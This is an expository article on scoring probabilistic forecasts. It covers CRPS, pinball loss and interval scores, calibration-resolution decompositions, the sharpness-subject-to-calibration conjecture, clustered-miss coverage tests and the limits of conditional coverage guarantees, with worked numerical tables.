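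They also studied tabular foundation models, which learn from many data tables and can then make predictions for a new one without retraining. They fine-tuned one of them, TabPFN, with a family of scores that generalises the CRPS by raising its distances to a power β. The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every value of β tested, while versions trained with larger values did not consistently do best on the scores used to train them. The experiments don't isolate the cause, but Landsgesell and colleagues suggest it may involve the training budget, the model's capacity and other settings. They recommend treating the training score as a setting to tune and choosing the evaluation score to suit the decision.

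Gneiting and Raftery show how much the choice of scoring rule can affect the width of intervals. They used 16,015 forecasts of air pressure two days ahead in the Pacific Northwest, from a five-member ensemble. The ensemble's spread was too small, so they issued normal distributions centred on the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation r times the ensemble's. They then found the r with the best average score.

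| Criterion | Best r |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 2.41 |
| Quadratic score | 2.18 |
| Spherical score | 1.84 |
| CRPS | 1.62 |
| 90% interval score | 1.72 |
| Density at the outcome (improper) | 0.05 |
| Probability within 1 millibar of the outcome (improper) | 0.02 |

The quadratic and spherical scores are two other proper scores based on the density. All the proper scores correctly showed that the ensemble's spread should be larger, while the improper ones gave their best values when there was almost no spread. The logarithmic score led to the widest distributions because the ensemble sometimes had very little spread, and only a large r prevented enormous penalties then.

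For the 90% intervals to contain 90% of the outcomes, r had to be 2.11. The r with the best CRPS gave intervals 23% narrower, and even the r with the best 90% interval score gave intervals 18% narrower. A single r can't correct every forecast, and the r with the best interval score makes the miss rate 10% only when each forecast is weighted by its ensemble's spread. Forecasts with little spread count for less in this average, so if they miss more often than the others, the unweighted miss rate is above 10%.

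## Can a forecast score well on CRPS and still undercover?

A forecast can score well on CRPS and still undercover, because the CRPS penalises overconfidence only lightly. Slightly more accurate predictions can more than make up for the penalty. The demand forecaster whose 90% intervals covered 68% of outcomes had an expected CRPS only 5% worse than the correct forecast's.

### The expected CRPS of an overconfident forecaster

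Suppose a forecaster's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the forecaster reports a standard deviation of s. The expected CRPS follows from the formula E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|.

1. The draw X from the forecast and the outcome x are independent, so their difference is normal with variance 1 + s². The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v is √(2v/π), so the first term is √(2(1 + s²)/π).
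2. Two draws from the forecast differ by a normal variable with variance 2s². Half its average absolute value is s/√π.
3. Subtracting the second term from the first gives

(√(2(1 + s²)) − s) / √π.

When s is 1, the formula gives its lowest value, 1/√π, or 0.564. For s near 1, the score exceeds this minimum by a fraction of about ¼(s − 1)². Understating the standard deviation by 10% therefore raises the score by about a quarter of a percent, and understating it by 20% raises the score by about 1%.

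The table compares this penalty with those of two other proper scores. The logarithmic score depends on the units of the outcome, so its increases are in points rather than percentages.

| Reported standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals | CRPS | 90% interval score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68% | +4.9% | +31% | +0.38 |
| 0.8 | 81% | +1.1% | +6.5% | +0.06 |
| 1 (correct) | 90% | 0.564 | 4.13 | 1.42 |
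| 1.25 | 96% | +1.4% | +6.8% | +0.04 |
| 1.67 | 99.4% | +8.2% | +34% | +0.19 |

At a reported standard deviation of 0.8, outcomes fall outside the 90% intervals almost twice as often as they should, yet the CRPS is only 1.1% worse.

### Why the penalty is so light

The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, and overconfidence raises that loss most at levels that contribute little to the average. The next table gives the expected pinball loss at four levels.

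| Quantile level | Correct forecast | Reported standard deviation 0.6 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0% |
| 75% | 0.318 | 0.330 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.103 | 0.135 | 31% |
| 99% | 0.027 | 0.051 | 91% |

The loss at the 99% level nearly doubles, but it was small to begin with. The largest losses are near the median, where a wrong standard deviation makes little difference. The levels below 5% and above 95% are a tenth of all levels but contribute only 2% of the correct forecast's CRPS.

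A small penalty is also hard to detect. Suppose an evaluator had both the correct and the overconfident forecasts for the same weeks. The weekly difference in CRPS would average 0.028, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. A test with the usual error rates would need about 100 independent weeks to detect that difference, whereas counting how many outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals would detect the overconfidence in about 20.

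In practice, nobody has the correct forecasts to compare with, so a mean CRPS of 0.592 alone doesn't show whether a forecaster's intervals are too narrow, too wide or calibrated. The score could come from this forecaster, whose 90% intervals cover 68% of outcomes, or from one with the same errors who reports a standard deviation of 1.5 and whose intervals cover almost 99%. It could also come from a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose errors are 4.9% larger.

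### A more accurate rival

Now suppose a rival's errors are 7% smaller than a calibrated forecaster's, with a standard deviation of 0.93, but the rival understates this spread by the same 40% and reports 0.56.

| | Calibrated forecaster | Overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 68% |
| Expected CRPS | 0.564 | 0.551 |
| Expected 90% interval score | 4.13 | 5.01 |

The rival beats the calibrated forecaster by 2.4% on CRPS, even though nearly a third of outcomes fall outside the rival's 90% intervals, but does 21% worse on the 90% interval score. A forecaster this overconfident needs errors 4.7% smaller than the calibrated forecaster's to match it on CRPS, and 23% smaller to match it on the interval score. In the stocking example, the interval score is exactly twice the planner's expected cost in thousands of dollars, so a planner who chose the rival by CRPS and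 trusted the stated quantiles would lose money.

The rival's lower CRPS reflects its better information about demand. Correcting the reported spread would lower the rival's CRPS to 0.525 and its interval score to 3.84, both better than the calibrated forecaster's. But the lower CRPS doesn't show that the rival's intervals are safe to use as issued.

### Splitting the score into three parts

A decomposition of the mean CRPS can separate the rival's better information from their poor calibration. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, trace the idea to Murphy's 1973 work on the Brier score. The evaluator scores three sets of forecasts against the same outcomes: the original forecasts, recalibrated versions of them, and a constant forecast equal to the distribution of all the outcomes. The parts are:

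- Miscalibration: the score of the original forecasts minus that of the recalibrated ones.
- Resolution: the score of the constant forecast minus that of the recalibrated ones. Arnold and colleagues call this discrimination.
- Uncertainty: the score of the constant forecast, which depends only on the outcomes.

The mean CRPS is then

miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Suppose weekly demand, measured in thousands of units, has a long-run standard deviation of 2. The constant forecast then has an expected CRPS of 2 × 0.564, or 1.128.

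| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 0 | 0 | 1.128 | 1.128 |
| Calibrated | 0 | 0.564 | 1.128 | 0.564 |
| Overconfident, same errors | 0.028 | 0.564 | 1.128 | 0.592 |
| Overconfident, errors 7% smaller | 0.026 | 0.604 | 1.128 | 0.551 |

The rival gains 0.040 in resolution and loses 0.026 through miscalibration, so it scores better overall. But 0.026 is less than 5% of its score, so the miscalibration looks harmless unless someone also counts how many outcomes fall outside its intervals. The miscalibration term also doesn't show whether intervals are too narrow or too wide. It is 0.046 for the forecaster who reports a standard deviation of 1.67 instead of 1, whose intervals cover too much.

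Better calibration can also make up for worse resolution. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts of the chance of a solar flare the next day. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were the worst of four at distinguishing days with flares from days without, but had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193) because the Dublin forecasts overstated the chance of flares. Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest plotting resolution against miscalibration, with parallel lines joining forecasts that have equal scores, to show how one offsets the other.

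With real forecasts, the evaluator has to estimate the recalibrated versions, and the results depend heavily on the estimation method. The most direct method groups identical forecasts and replaces each with the distribution of outcomes in its group. If no two forecasts are identical, each group contains one outcome, so each recalibrated forecast matches its outcome exactly and the method attributes the entire score to miscalibration.

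Hersbach's method, published in 2000, avoids this problem for ensembles. For each gap between neighbouring members, it compares the share of members below the gap with how often the outcome was below it, squares the difference and multiplies by the gap's average width. The sum over all gaps is the miscalibration. Like a rank histogram, this check can miss errors that cancel across occasions. Hersbach defined resolution as whatever remained, and Arnold and colleagues point out that it can be negative.

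Their own method recalibrates the forecasts, assuming only that higher forecasts should go with higher outcomes. For a 52-member ensemble forecasting rain at Frankfurt Airport a day ahead, the mean CRPS was 0.75. Their method attributed 0.34 of this (45%) to miscalibration, while a slightly modified version of Hersbach's attributed 0.08 (11%).

The newer method can compare two forecasts only if one is higher at every quantile. Normal forecasts with different standard deviations never meet this condition, because their cumulative distribution functions cross. If few forecasts are comparable, the method approaches the direct one and overstates miscalibration. To avoid this, Arnold and colleagues ignore the far tails, where many of the crossings occur, as long as doing so changes the mean CRPS by less than a thousandth. Even then, the recalibrated forecasts are fitted to the outcomes used to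 score them, so in a small sample a calibrated forecaster will usually appear somewhat miscalibrated.

### Do these scores favour sharpness?

Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) go further in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, arguing that the pinball loss strikes an arbitrary balance between calibration and sharpness, and that with very flexible models this balance can be "heavily skewed towards sharpness". Their criticism would also apply to the CRPS.

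They prove that for any set of forecasts with perfect average calibration on a finite dataset, another set exists with a lower pinball loss and worse calibration. Suppose a forecaster issues a 95% quantile for each of 200 weeks, and demand is at or below it in exactly 190. In one of the other ten weeks, the quantile is 11,645 units and demand is 12,000. Following the proof, we raise that week's quantile to about 15,370. This halves the week's loss, from 337 to 169, but demand is now at or below the quantile in 191 weeks, or 95.5%.

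This result doesn't show that the pinball loss favours sharpness. The proof requires knowing the outcome before choosing which quantile to change, so it doesn't apply to expected scores for new outcomes. The change in this example also widens the forecast, because it raises an upper quantile. The same construction narrows the forecast only when it raises a lower quantile.

The normal forecaster's expected CRPS is lowest when the reported standard deviation equals the true one (s = 1), so understating the spread does not improve the expected score. Whether the CRPS penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence depends on how the error is measured. Multiplying the true standard deviation by 0.6 raises the expected CRPS by 4.9%, while dividing it by 0.6 raises it by 8.2%, so overconfidence is penalised less when the two errors are equal as ratios. Overconfidence is penalised more when they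 are equal as differences, because s = 1.4 raises the expected CRPS by only 3.3%, compared with 4.9% for s = 0.6. The logarithmic score penalises overconfidence more by either comparison.

Chung and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained a neural network on the pinball loss using synthetic data. As training went on, its loss on the test data kept falling, but its calibration on those data got worse and its forecasts got narrower. By the time they would have stopped training, the forecasts were narrower than the true noise in the data. They report that regularisation, a standard way to prevent overfitting, did not solve the problem.

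The example of the rival forecaster suggests that if training makes the network more accurate, the gain can outweigh the small penalty for growing overconfidence, so the total loss keeps falling. This can happen even if the score doesn't favour narrow forecasts. Chung and colleagues propose training with separate terms for calibration and sharpness, which lets the user choose the balance. They also propose training on the interval score.

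But training on the pinball loss doesn't always produce overconfidence. Adler and colleagues found no systematic overconfidence in the short-term forecasts of five time series foundation models. They think this is probably because the models were trained on a form of the pinball loss. The exception was a dataset of patent filings, on which every model they tested was overconfident.

### Rankings on real data

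Adler and colleagues warn against using scores like the CRPS to judge calibration. They examined the weighted quantile loss, a common substitute for the CRPS that divides the total pinball loss by the total size of the outcomes. On blood glucose readings from 16 people, ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had the best loss of the seven models but was the worst calibrated.

| Glucose forecasts | ARIMA | TiRex (foundation model) |
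|---|---|---|
| Weighted quantile loss | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Scaled error of the median forecast | 5.96 | 5.84 |
| Probabilistic calibration error | 0.141 | 0.031 |
| Nominal minus empirical coverage | −0.280 | −0.027 |
| Scaled interval width | 1.97 | 0.91 |

ARIMA's intervals covered far too many readings and were more than twice as wide as TiRex's, so narrow intervals don't explain its score. On daily crime counts in New York, the neural network N-BEATS likewise had the best loss despite poor calibration and intervals that were too wide.

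Adler and colleagues attribute the glucose result to the link between the loss and point accuracy. Across the glucose series, the loss was closely related to the error of the median forecast, and ARIMA had the second-lowest median-forecast error. This can't fully explain the result, because TiRex was slightly more accurate than ARIMA as well as better calibrated. The loss and the median-forecast error scale each person's errors differently, which may explain why ARIMA still had the lower loss, though only by 0.5%.

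A contest in spatial statistics provides evidence on the other side. In 2019, Heaton and colleagues compared 12 methods on a satellite image of land-surface temperatures in the south-central United States. The methods learned from 105,569 pixels and predicted another 42,740, which the organisers had hidden using the cloud pattern from a different day. *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next* (Castruccio, 2026) re-examined the results.

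| Method | CRPS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| SPDE approach | 0.83°C | 97% |
| Nearest-neighbour Gaussian process | 0.85°C | 95% |
| LatticeKrig | 0.87°C | 96% |
| The other nine | Higher | 36% to 93% |

The three methods with the lowest CRPS were the only ones to reach nominal coverage, so choosing by CRPS would have led to reliable intervals. But these methods were also among the most accurate, and a rival like the one above would have separated accuracy from calibration. The evidence is also limited because the contest used only one image, with correlated errors at neighbouring pixels.

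Castruccio then ran 25 methods on the same image, including several newer machine-learning models. Of these, TabICL, a tabular foundation model, had the lowest approximate CRPS. Its probabilistic calibration error was still high, with PIT values differing from uniformity by an average of 0.138. A neural process model had the lowest calibration error, 0.089, but was far less accurate. In every family of methods, the typical 90% interval covered too few pixels, largely because all the methods underpredicted temperatures in one hot area under the clouds. Kriging methods, which estimate each value from nearby observations, came close to nominal coverage partly because their intervals were wide enough to compensate for this bias.

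A low CRPS doesn't guarantee accurate point forecasts either. Castruccio also ran a trial contest on daily rainfall over the Alps. With ten years of past data and few observed locations, a diffusion model, which generates random samples of possible rainfall, had a better CRPS than kriging but a less accurate mean.

### Scores calculated from a few quantiles

Many evaluators approximate the CRPS from the pinball losses at a fixed list of levels. Castruccio used the 19 levels from 5% to 95%. This score doesn't depend on the forecast beyond the outermost quantiles, so two forecasters whose quantiles agree from 5% to 95% get identical scores even if one's 99% quantile is far higher than the other's. The score also can't test a 95% interval, because the ends of that interval are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

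Leaving out the outer levels reduces the penalty for overconfidence further. For the forecaster who reports 0.6, the penalty falls from 4.9% to 4.5% with 19 levels and to 4.0% with the nine levels from 10% to 90%.

Approximate scores aren't directly comparable with exact ones either. Castruccio warns that the approximation understates the CRPS when observations fall far outside the listed quantiles. Whether the score is too low or too high also depends on how the evaluator averages the losses. Multiplying each loss by the spacing between levels, 0.05, counts the outer levels as zero and makes the score too low. A plain average over the 19 levels makes the score of a normal forecast slightly too high, so the calibrated forecaster gets 0.591 instead of 0.564. We therefore can't conclude from TabICL's approximate score of 0.80°C that it beat the contest's best method, which scored 0.83°C.

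The omission matters most when many outcomes fall in the tails. On the satellite image, Castruccio extended each forecast in a straight line beyond its outermost quantiles until the cumulative probability reached 0 or 1. Even this extended range missed 21% of the pixels for the median method and 40% for gradient boosting, a method based on decision trees. A calibrated forecaster would have only 10% of pixels outside the narrower range between the 5% and 95% quantiles.

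Even the exact CRPS gives the tails little weight. Arnold and colleagues cite two studies that cast doubt on whether an average CRPS can distinguish between forecasts with different tails. A user who depends on a 95% or 99% interval therefore needs a coverage count and an interval score at that level as well as the CRPS.

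## Is maximising sharpness subject to calibration the right rule?

When Gneiting and colleagues proposed the rule in 2007, they conjectured, but did not prove, that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to finding the ideal forecaster, who always issues the true distribution. Whether this is true depends largely on what "calibration" means, and even researchers who accept the conjecture disagree about how useful the rule is.

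### The conjecture and a counterexample

Gneiting and colleagues deliberately stated the conjecture loosely and offered two readings. In the stronger one, a forecaster who meets sufficiently strict calibration conditions must eventually match the ideal forecaster. In the weaker one, a sufficiently calibrated forecaster's distributions can be no sharper than the ideal forecaster's.

Probabilistic calibration is not strict enough for even the weaker reading. The counterexample in the 2007 paper has two occasions, which we can think of as a changeable day and a settled day. The true distributions, G₁ and G₂, are symmetric about zero. For some number a above 1, the forecaster issues

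F₁(x) = ½[G₁(x) + G₂(x/a)] and F₂(x) = F₁(ax).

Suppose a is 2 and the outcomes are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the changeable day and 0.25 on the settled day.

| | Changeable day | Settled day | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 1 | 0.06 | 1.06 in total |
| Forecast variance | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 in total |
| Width of true 90% interval | 3.29 | 0.82 | 2.06 on average |
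| Width of forecast 90% interval | 2.61 | 1.31 | 1.96 on average |
| Coverage of forecast 90% interval | 81% | 99% | 90% on average |

The forecasts are too narrow on the changeable day and too wide on the settled day, and these errors cancel at every probability level. If the p quantile of F₁ is x, the p quantile of F₂ is x/2. The average probability that the outcome falls below the forecast's p quantile is then ½[G₁(x) + G₂(x/2)], which equals F₁(x), or p. The forecaster is therefore probabilistically calibrated, yet the total variance of the forecasts is 26% lower than that of the true distributions. The true distributions still have the better CRPS, at 0.353 against 0.361.

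Marginal calibration, which compares the average forecast with the distribution of outcomes, is no better a safeguard. A forecaster could draw a temperature at random from the climate records each day and predict it with near certainty. These forecasts would be marginally calibrated and extremely sharp.

Gneiting and colleagues could prove the weaker reading only for climatological forecasts. If a forecaster issues the same distribution F on every occasion and is probabilistically calibrated, F must be the average of the true distributions. Its variance is then

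var(F) = average of var(G_t) + variance of the means of the G_t.

The second term is never negative, so the variance of F is at least the average variance of the true distributions, and equals it only if those distributions all have the same mean. In the simulation with four forecasters, each term contributes 1 to the climatological variance of 2.

Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, announced a proof of the weaker reading for all probabilistically calibrated forecasts. The two-day example contradicts this result, because the average variance is 0.39 for the forecasts and 0.53 for the truth. In the proof, Pal picks an occasion at random and treats its PIT value as independent of which occasion it was. In the example, PIT values gather in the middle on settled days and near 0 and 1 on changeable days, so they depend on the occasion.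 Pal published a correction, *Amendments and Corrections* (2010).

### Are existing tests good enough?

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, questioned whether the rule was needed. The simulation that motivated it had shown that PIT histograms couldn't distinguish the ideal forecaster from three others. Mitchell and Wallis considered the simulation unrealistic for time series because it draws the state of the weather independently each time, so past outcomes don't help predict the next one. Most economic series depend partly on their past values, and a forecaster who ignores this will tend to make similar errors in successive periods. Testing whether PIT values are independent, as well as uniform, can reveal this mistake.

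They presented a more realistic example and concluded in the working-paper version that sharpness was unnecessary as an additional criterion. In the example, each value depends on the previous two:

Y_t = 0.15Y_{t−1} + 0.2Y_{t−2} + ε_t,

where ε_t is a standard normal error. Tsyplakov re-ran it in 2013 with 5,000 simulated series of 150 periods. The last column of the table shows how often a test at the 5% level found a correlation between the forecasts' means and their PIT values, after converting the PIT values to a normal scale. Autocalibrated forecasts should have no such correlation.

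| Forecast | Autocalibrated? | Expected logarithmic score | Had the best score | Failed the correlation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (uses both previous values) | Yes | 1.418 | 66.5% | 4.5% |
| Equal mixture of the next two forecasts | No | 1.425 | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Uses only the value two periods back | Yes | 1.430 | 12.2% | 4.3% |
| Uses only the latest value | Yes | 1.438 | 6.8% | 4.5% |
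| Climatological | Yes | 1.456 | 1.2% | – |
| Unfocused (ideal plus random noise) | No | 1.529 | 0.1% | 99.8% |

These results partly support Mitchell and Wallis. The unfocused forecaster's PIT values are uniform and independent, so the forecasts have what Mitchell and Wallis call "complete calibration" despite having the worst score. But the correlation test, which follows an idea of theirs, almost always detects the fault. Another test compares the difference between two forecasts' scores with the difference expected if one of them were right. It rejected the climatological forecast 92.6% of the time when the other forecast was the ideal one, and still did so 62.7% of the time when the other forecast used only the latest value.

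Tests can miss serious flaws in a forecast when there is no better forecast to compare it with. *Evaluating density forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011), a comment on Mitchell and Wallis's paper, describes a series that looks like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each value depends on the previous one through a formula too complicated for ordinary PIT tests to detect. The standard normal forecast passes these tests, but a forecaster who knew the formula could issue intervals a tenth as wide or even narrower, depending on how much noise the series contains. Comparing average scores would show which forecaster was better.

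Tsyplakov also objected to defining complete calibration by PIT values alone. If a forecaster predicts one step ahead using only the series' own past, uniform and independent PIT values establish that the forecasts are ideal for that information. They don't establish this if the forecaster could also have used other series. Ideal forecasts several steps ahead can also have dependent PIT values.

### The proof for autocalibrated forecasts

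Tsyplakov proved that the conjecture is true if "calibration" means autocalibration. As before, S(F, x) is the penalty under a proper score, and S(F, G) is its expected value when outcomes follow G.

1. Take all the occasions on which the forecaster issued a particular distribution F. Under autocalibration, the outcomes on those occasions follow F, so the expected penalty is S(F, F).
2. Averaging over all the distributions the forecaster issued gives E[S(F, x)] = E[S(F, F)].
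3. S(F, F) depends only on the forecast and measures its spread. For the logarithmic score it is the entropy of F, and for the CRPS of a normal forecast it is proportional to the standard deviation. Among autocalibrated forecasts, a lower expected penalty therefore means a sharper forecast.
4. Now let G be the true distribution of the outcome given the information available. Because the score is proper, no forecast based on that information has a lower expected penalty than G. Since G is itself autocalibrated, it is also the sharpest autocalibrated forecast that anyone can make from that information.

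The previous table illustrates steps 2 and 3. The standard deviation is 1.021 for the forecast that uses only the latest value and 1 for the ideal forecast. Their entropies differ by log(1.021), or 0.02, which matches the difference between their scores of 1.438 and 1.418.

The two-day counterexample doesn't contradict the proof, because its forecasts are not autocalibrated. Whenever the forecaster issues F₁, the outcome follows the wider distribution G₁.

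Tsyplakov proved the rule but called it "difficult to apply in practice". Perfect autocalibration may be out of reach, and a proper score already balances calibration and sharpness. The mixture in the table isn't autocalibrated, so a strict reading of the rule would reject it in favour of the forecast that uses only the value two periods back, even though the mixture has the better expected score (1.425 against 1.430).

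Autocalibration is also hard to verify when a forecaster rarely issues the same distribution twice. Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, adds that an outsider usually can't test whether a forecast is ideal for the forecaster's own information. Someone who evaluates the Swedish central bank's inflation forecasts, for instance, can't see all the information the bank used, so they can test only whether the forecasts are calibrated given public information and the forecasts themselves. Forecasts that pass checks of both probabilistic and marginal calibration may still not be autocalibrated.

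### What the proof means for intervals

Correct average coverage is a much weaker condition than the autocalibration that the proof requires. In the two-day example, someone who checked average coverage and then chose the narrowest intervals would prefer the forecaster's intervals to those from the true distribution, because the forecaster's are 5% narrower. A coverage check can show that a forecast is miscalibrated, but when two forecasts pass it, the sharper one isn't necessarily better.

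Measuring sharpness by interval width causes a second problem, because the proof measures it by S(F, F). Suppose the next day's high always has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 1°F on 19 days out of 20 and 20°F on the other day, when a storm is possible. One forecaster knows which days have a storm risk and issues the true distribution each day. The other doesn't know and always issues the long-run distribution, but both are autocalibrated.

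| | Knows the storm days | Doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 90% |
| Average width of 90% intervals | 6.4°F | 3.8°F |
| Average variance | 20.95 | 20.95 |
| Expected CRPS | 1.10 | 1.30 |

The less informed forecaster is much sharper by average interval width, the two are equal by variance, and the better-informed forecaster is sharper by the CRPS. The less informed forecaster's intervals are narrow because they leave out nearly all the storm-day outcomes, which make up only 5% of the total. So even when forecasters are fully autocalibrated, the one with the narrowest intervals may not be the best.

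Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, still describes maximising sharpness subject to calibration as a central objective of probabilistic forecasting. But Syrjänen notes that researchers have studied measures of sharpness less than measures of calibration, and that variance and entropy can rank distributions differently. Average interval width is easy to understand and often adequate when the distributions have similar shapes. When uncertainty varies greatly between occasions, the interval score or the CRPS is a safer basis for choosing between forecasters with equal coverage.

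### Information can matter more than calibration

In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Pohle (2020) replaces sharpness with resolution, the amount of useful information in the forecasts. A proper score decomposes into three parts, and the forecaster can change only two of them, miscalibration and resolution. Pohle therefore recommends reducing miscalibration and increasing resolution together, instead of requiring perfect calibration first. For autocalibrated forecasts, this is the same as maximising sharpness.

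Unlike the original rule, Pohle's principle also applies to point forecasts and to miscalibrated forecasts. It follows directly from the decomposition, so it is as well justified as the score it uses. The choice of score therefore also determines how much miscalibration a gain in information can offset.

Pohle illustrates the trade-off with forecasters like those in the 2007 simulation. The outcome is the sum of μ and an unpredictable error, each with variance 1. A noisily informed forecaster sees μ with an added error of variance 0.5 but doesn't allow for this error. Another knows μ exactly but reverses its sign. The last column gives the width of each forecaster's 90% intervals after full recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the actual distribution of outcomes when the forecaster issues it.

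| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average squared error | Expected CRPS | Width after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 90% | 1 | 0.56 | 3.29 |
| Noisily informed | 82% | 1.5 | 0.70 | 3.80 |
| Climatological | 90% | 2 | 0.80 | 4.65 |
| Sign-reversed | 54% | 5 | 1.39 | 3.29 |

A strict coverage rule would choose the climatological forecaster over the noisily informed one, even though the noisily informed one does better on both scores. Which forecaster does better depends on the amount of noise. Without recalibration, the noisily informed forecaster does better on squared error if the noise variance is below 1, on the CRPS if it is below 0.91, and on the 90% interval score if it is below 0.69.

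After recalibration, the noisily informed forecaster is better than the climatological forecaster however large the noise is. If the noise has variance s², the recalibrated forecast has variance 1 + s²/(1 + s²), which is always less than the climatological forecaster's 2. This is the best argument against putting coverage first, because a miscalibrated forecast may contain information that recalibration can recover. Recalibrating the climatological forecast leaves it unchanged, because it has no such information. The sign-reversed forecaster has the worst coverage in the table, but correcting the sign makes it as good as the informed forecaster.

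In practice, that information can be hard to recover. Widening the sign-reversed forecaster's intervals until they covered 90% of outcomes would make them 7.36 wide, much wider than climatology's. To discover the reversed sign, an evaluator needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and the error must persist. Pohle acknowledges that forecasters seldom know their systematic errors exactly and that structural change can make those errors harder to correct. Resolution is also harder to measure than sharpness, because it requires estimating how outcomes are distributed after each forecast.

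Coverage therefore still needs to be checked first, but the argument limits what should follow from a failed check. Someone who must use the intervals as issued needs to know that the nominal 90% intervals contain only 82% of outcomes. Someone who can recalibrate the forecasts should do so before comparing them, and shouldn't discard a forecaster for undercoverage alone.

Pohle's analysis of economic forecasts shows that a forecast's main fault is sometimes a lack of information. Average forecasts of US inflation and growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters showed no sign of miscalibration, but were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. Almost all of the drop in accuracy came from lower resolution, which a calibration check would have missed.

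In the Bank of England's forecasts of GDP growth, the 10%, 20% and 30% quantiles contained substantial information up to three quarters ahead, with little miscalibration. The 80% and 90% quantiles had virtually no resolution and some miscalibration, so they scored worse than a constant forecast at every horizon. Recalibration could remove the miscalibration, but it would leave those upper quantiles roughly as good as the constant forecast.

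## What can correct average coverage conceal?

Suppose an analyst gives the same 90% interval for a share's return every day, from −1.29% to 1.29%. Daily returns are normal with a mean of zero. Their standard deviation is 0.5% on calm days and 1.74% on turbulent ones, and one day in five is turbulent. The interval contains 99% of returns on calm days but only 54% on turbulent days, so its average coverage is

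0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%.

An evaluator who checks only the overall hit rate will not see that 92% of the misses happen on turbulent days, when an investor most needs a reliable interval. Correct intervals would extend 0.82% on each side on calm days and 2.86% on turbulent days, and would be 5% narrower on average.

Conditional coverage is coverage within a subset of cases, such as the turbulent days. An evaluator who knows which days were turbulent can measure it by counting how many of those days' outcomes fell inside their intervals. A record of 250 days has about 50 turbulent ones, so the standard error of coverage for 90% intervals is 4.2 percentage points, and coverage of 54% is far too low to be chance.

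### Clustered misses

Often the evaluator doesn't know which days to put in the subset. But turbulence tends to last, so misses come in clusters, and Christoffersen's 1998 test checks for these clusters. A good forecaster's misses should occur at the right rate and be unpredictable from what was known when the forecast was made. The simplest such information is whether the previous interval missed.

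Suppose that nine out of ten turbulent days are followed by another turbulent day. The analyst's interval then misses 38% of the time after a miss, but only 7% of the time after a hit. Over 250 pairs of successive days, the counts would typically be close to these:

| | Hit the next day | Miss the next day |
|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 210 | 15 |
| After a miss | 15 | 10 |

Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, sets out the test as a sum of two likelihood ratios:

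LR_cc = LR_uc + LR_ind.

LR_uc measures how far the overall miss rate is from the nominal one. Here it is zero, because 25 misses in 250 is exactly 10%. LR_ind measures how much better the data fit two miss rates, π₀ after a hit and π₁ after a miss, than a single rate π:

LR_ind = 2[210 log((1 − π₀)/(1 − π)) + 15 log(π₀/π) + 15 log((1 − π₁)/(1 − π)) + 10 log(π₁/π)].

With π₀ = 15/225, π₁ = 10/25 and π = 0.1, LR_cc is 18.7. If misses were independent and had the right rate, LR_cc would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. It would then exceed 5.99 in only 5% of records and reach 18.7 in about one in 11,000, so the test easily detects the analyst's mistake.

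The test is much weaker when misses are rare. Banks report value at risk, a loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. Lopez simulated returns whose variance changed from day to day, then tested a model that always used the correct long-run variance. The model failed the test that counts misses in only 21% of the simulated years, and the joint test in only 25%.

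*Backtesting Value-at-Risk* also finds that the 1998 test has little power in samples of realistic size, and develops a test based on the time between misses. With a 1% miss rate, the wait should average 100 days. Clustering produces too many short waits and some very long ones between clusters.

Askanazi and colleagues note that forecasts for several days ahead need a different version of the test, because overlapping horizons can make even an ideal forecaster's hits dependent. Some failures are unrelated to timing. If a clinic's intervals are too narrow for young patients, who arrive in no particular order, the misses won't cluster.

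### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every case

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses 95% intervals to tell each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Coverage could be 95% over all patients but zero for those under 25, provided that they make up no more than 5% of patients and the intervals cover nearly everyone else.

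Ideally, each interval would have a 95% chance of containing the particular patient's outcome, given their age, symptoms and family history. Conformal prediction can guarantee 95% coverage on average without assumptions about how outcomes are distributed, provided that past and new patients come from the same population. Barber and colleagues recount a proof, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that when patients' characteristics vary continuously, any method that guarantees this coverage for each patient under the same conditions must give intervals of infinite expected width, which makes it useless in practice.

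Past records can't rule out an unusual outcome for a rare kind of patient. Suppose a method has 1,000 records, and only one patient in a million closely resembles the new one. There is then a 99.9% chance that the records include nobody similar. Patients of this kind might all have some unusual outcome y, and the records would almost certainly look the same whatever y was. To keep its guarantee, the method must therefore include y in about 95% of its intervals for these patients. Since y could be any number, the expected width is infinite. A method can meet the guarantee by randomly giving the whole range 95% of the time and an empty interval otherwise, but such intervals are useless.

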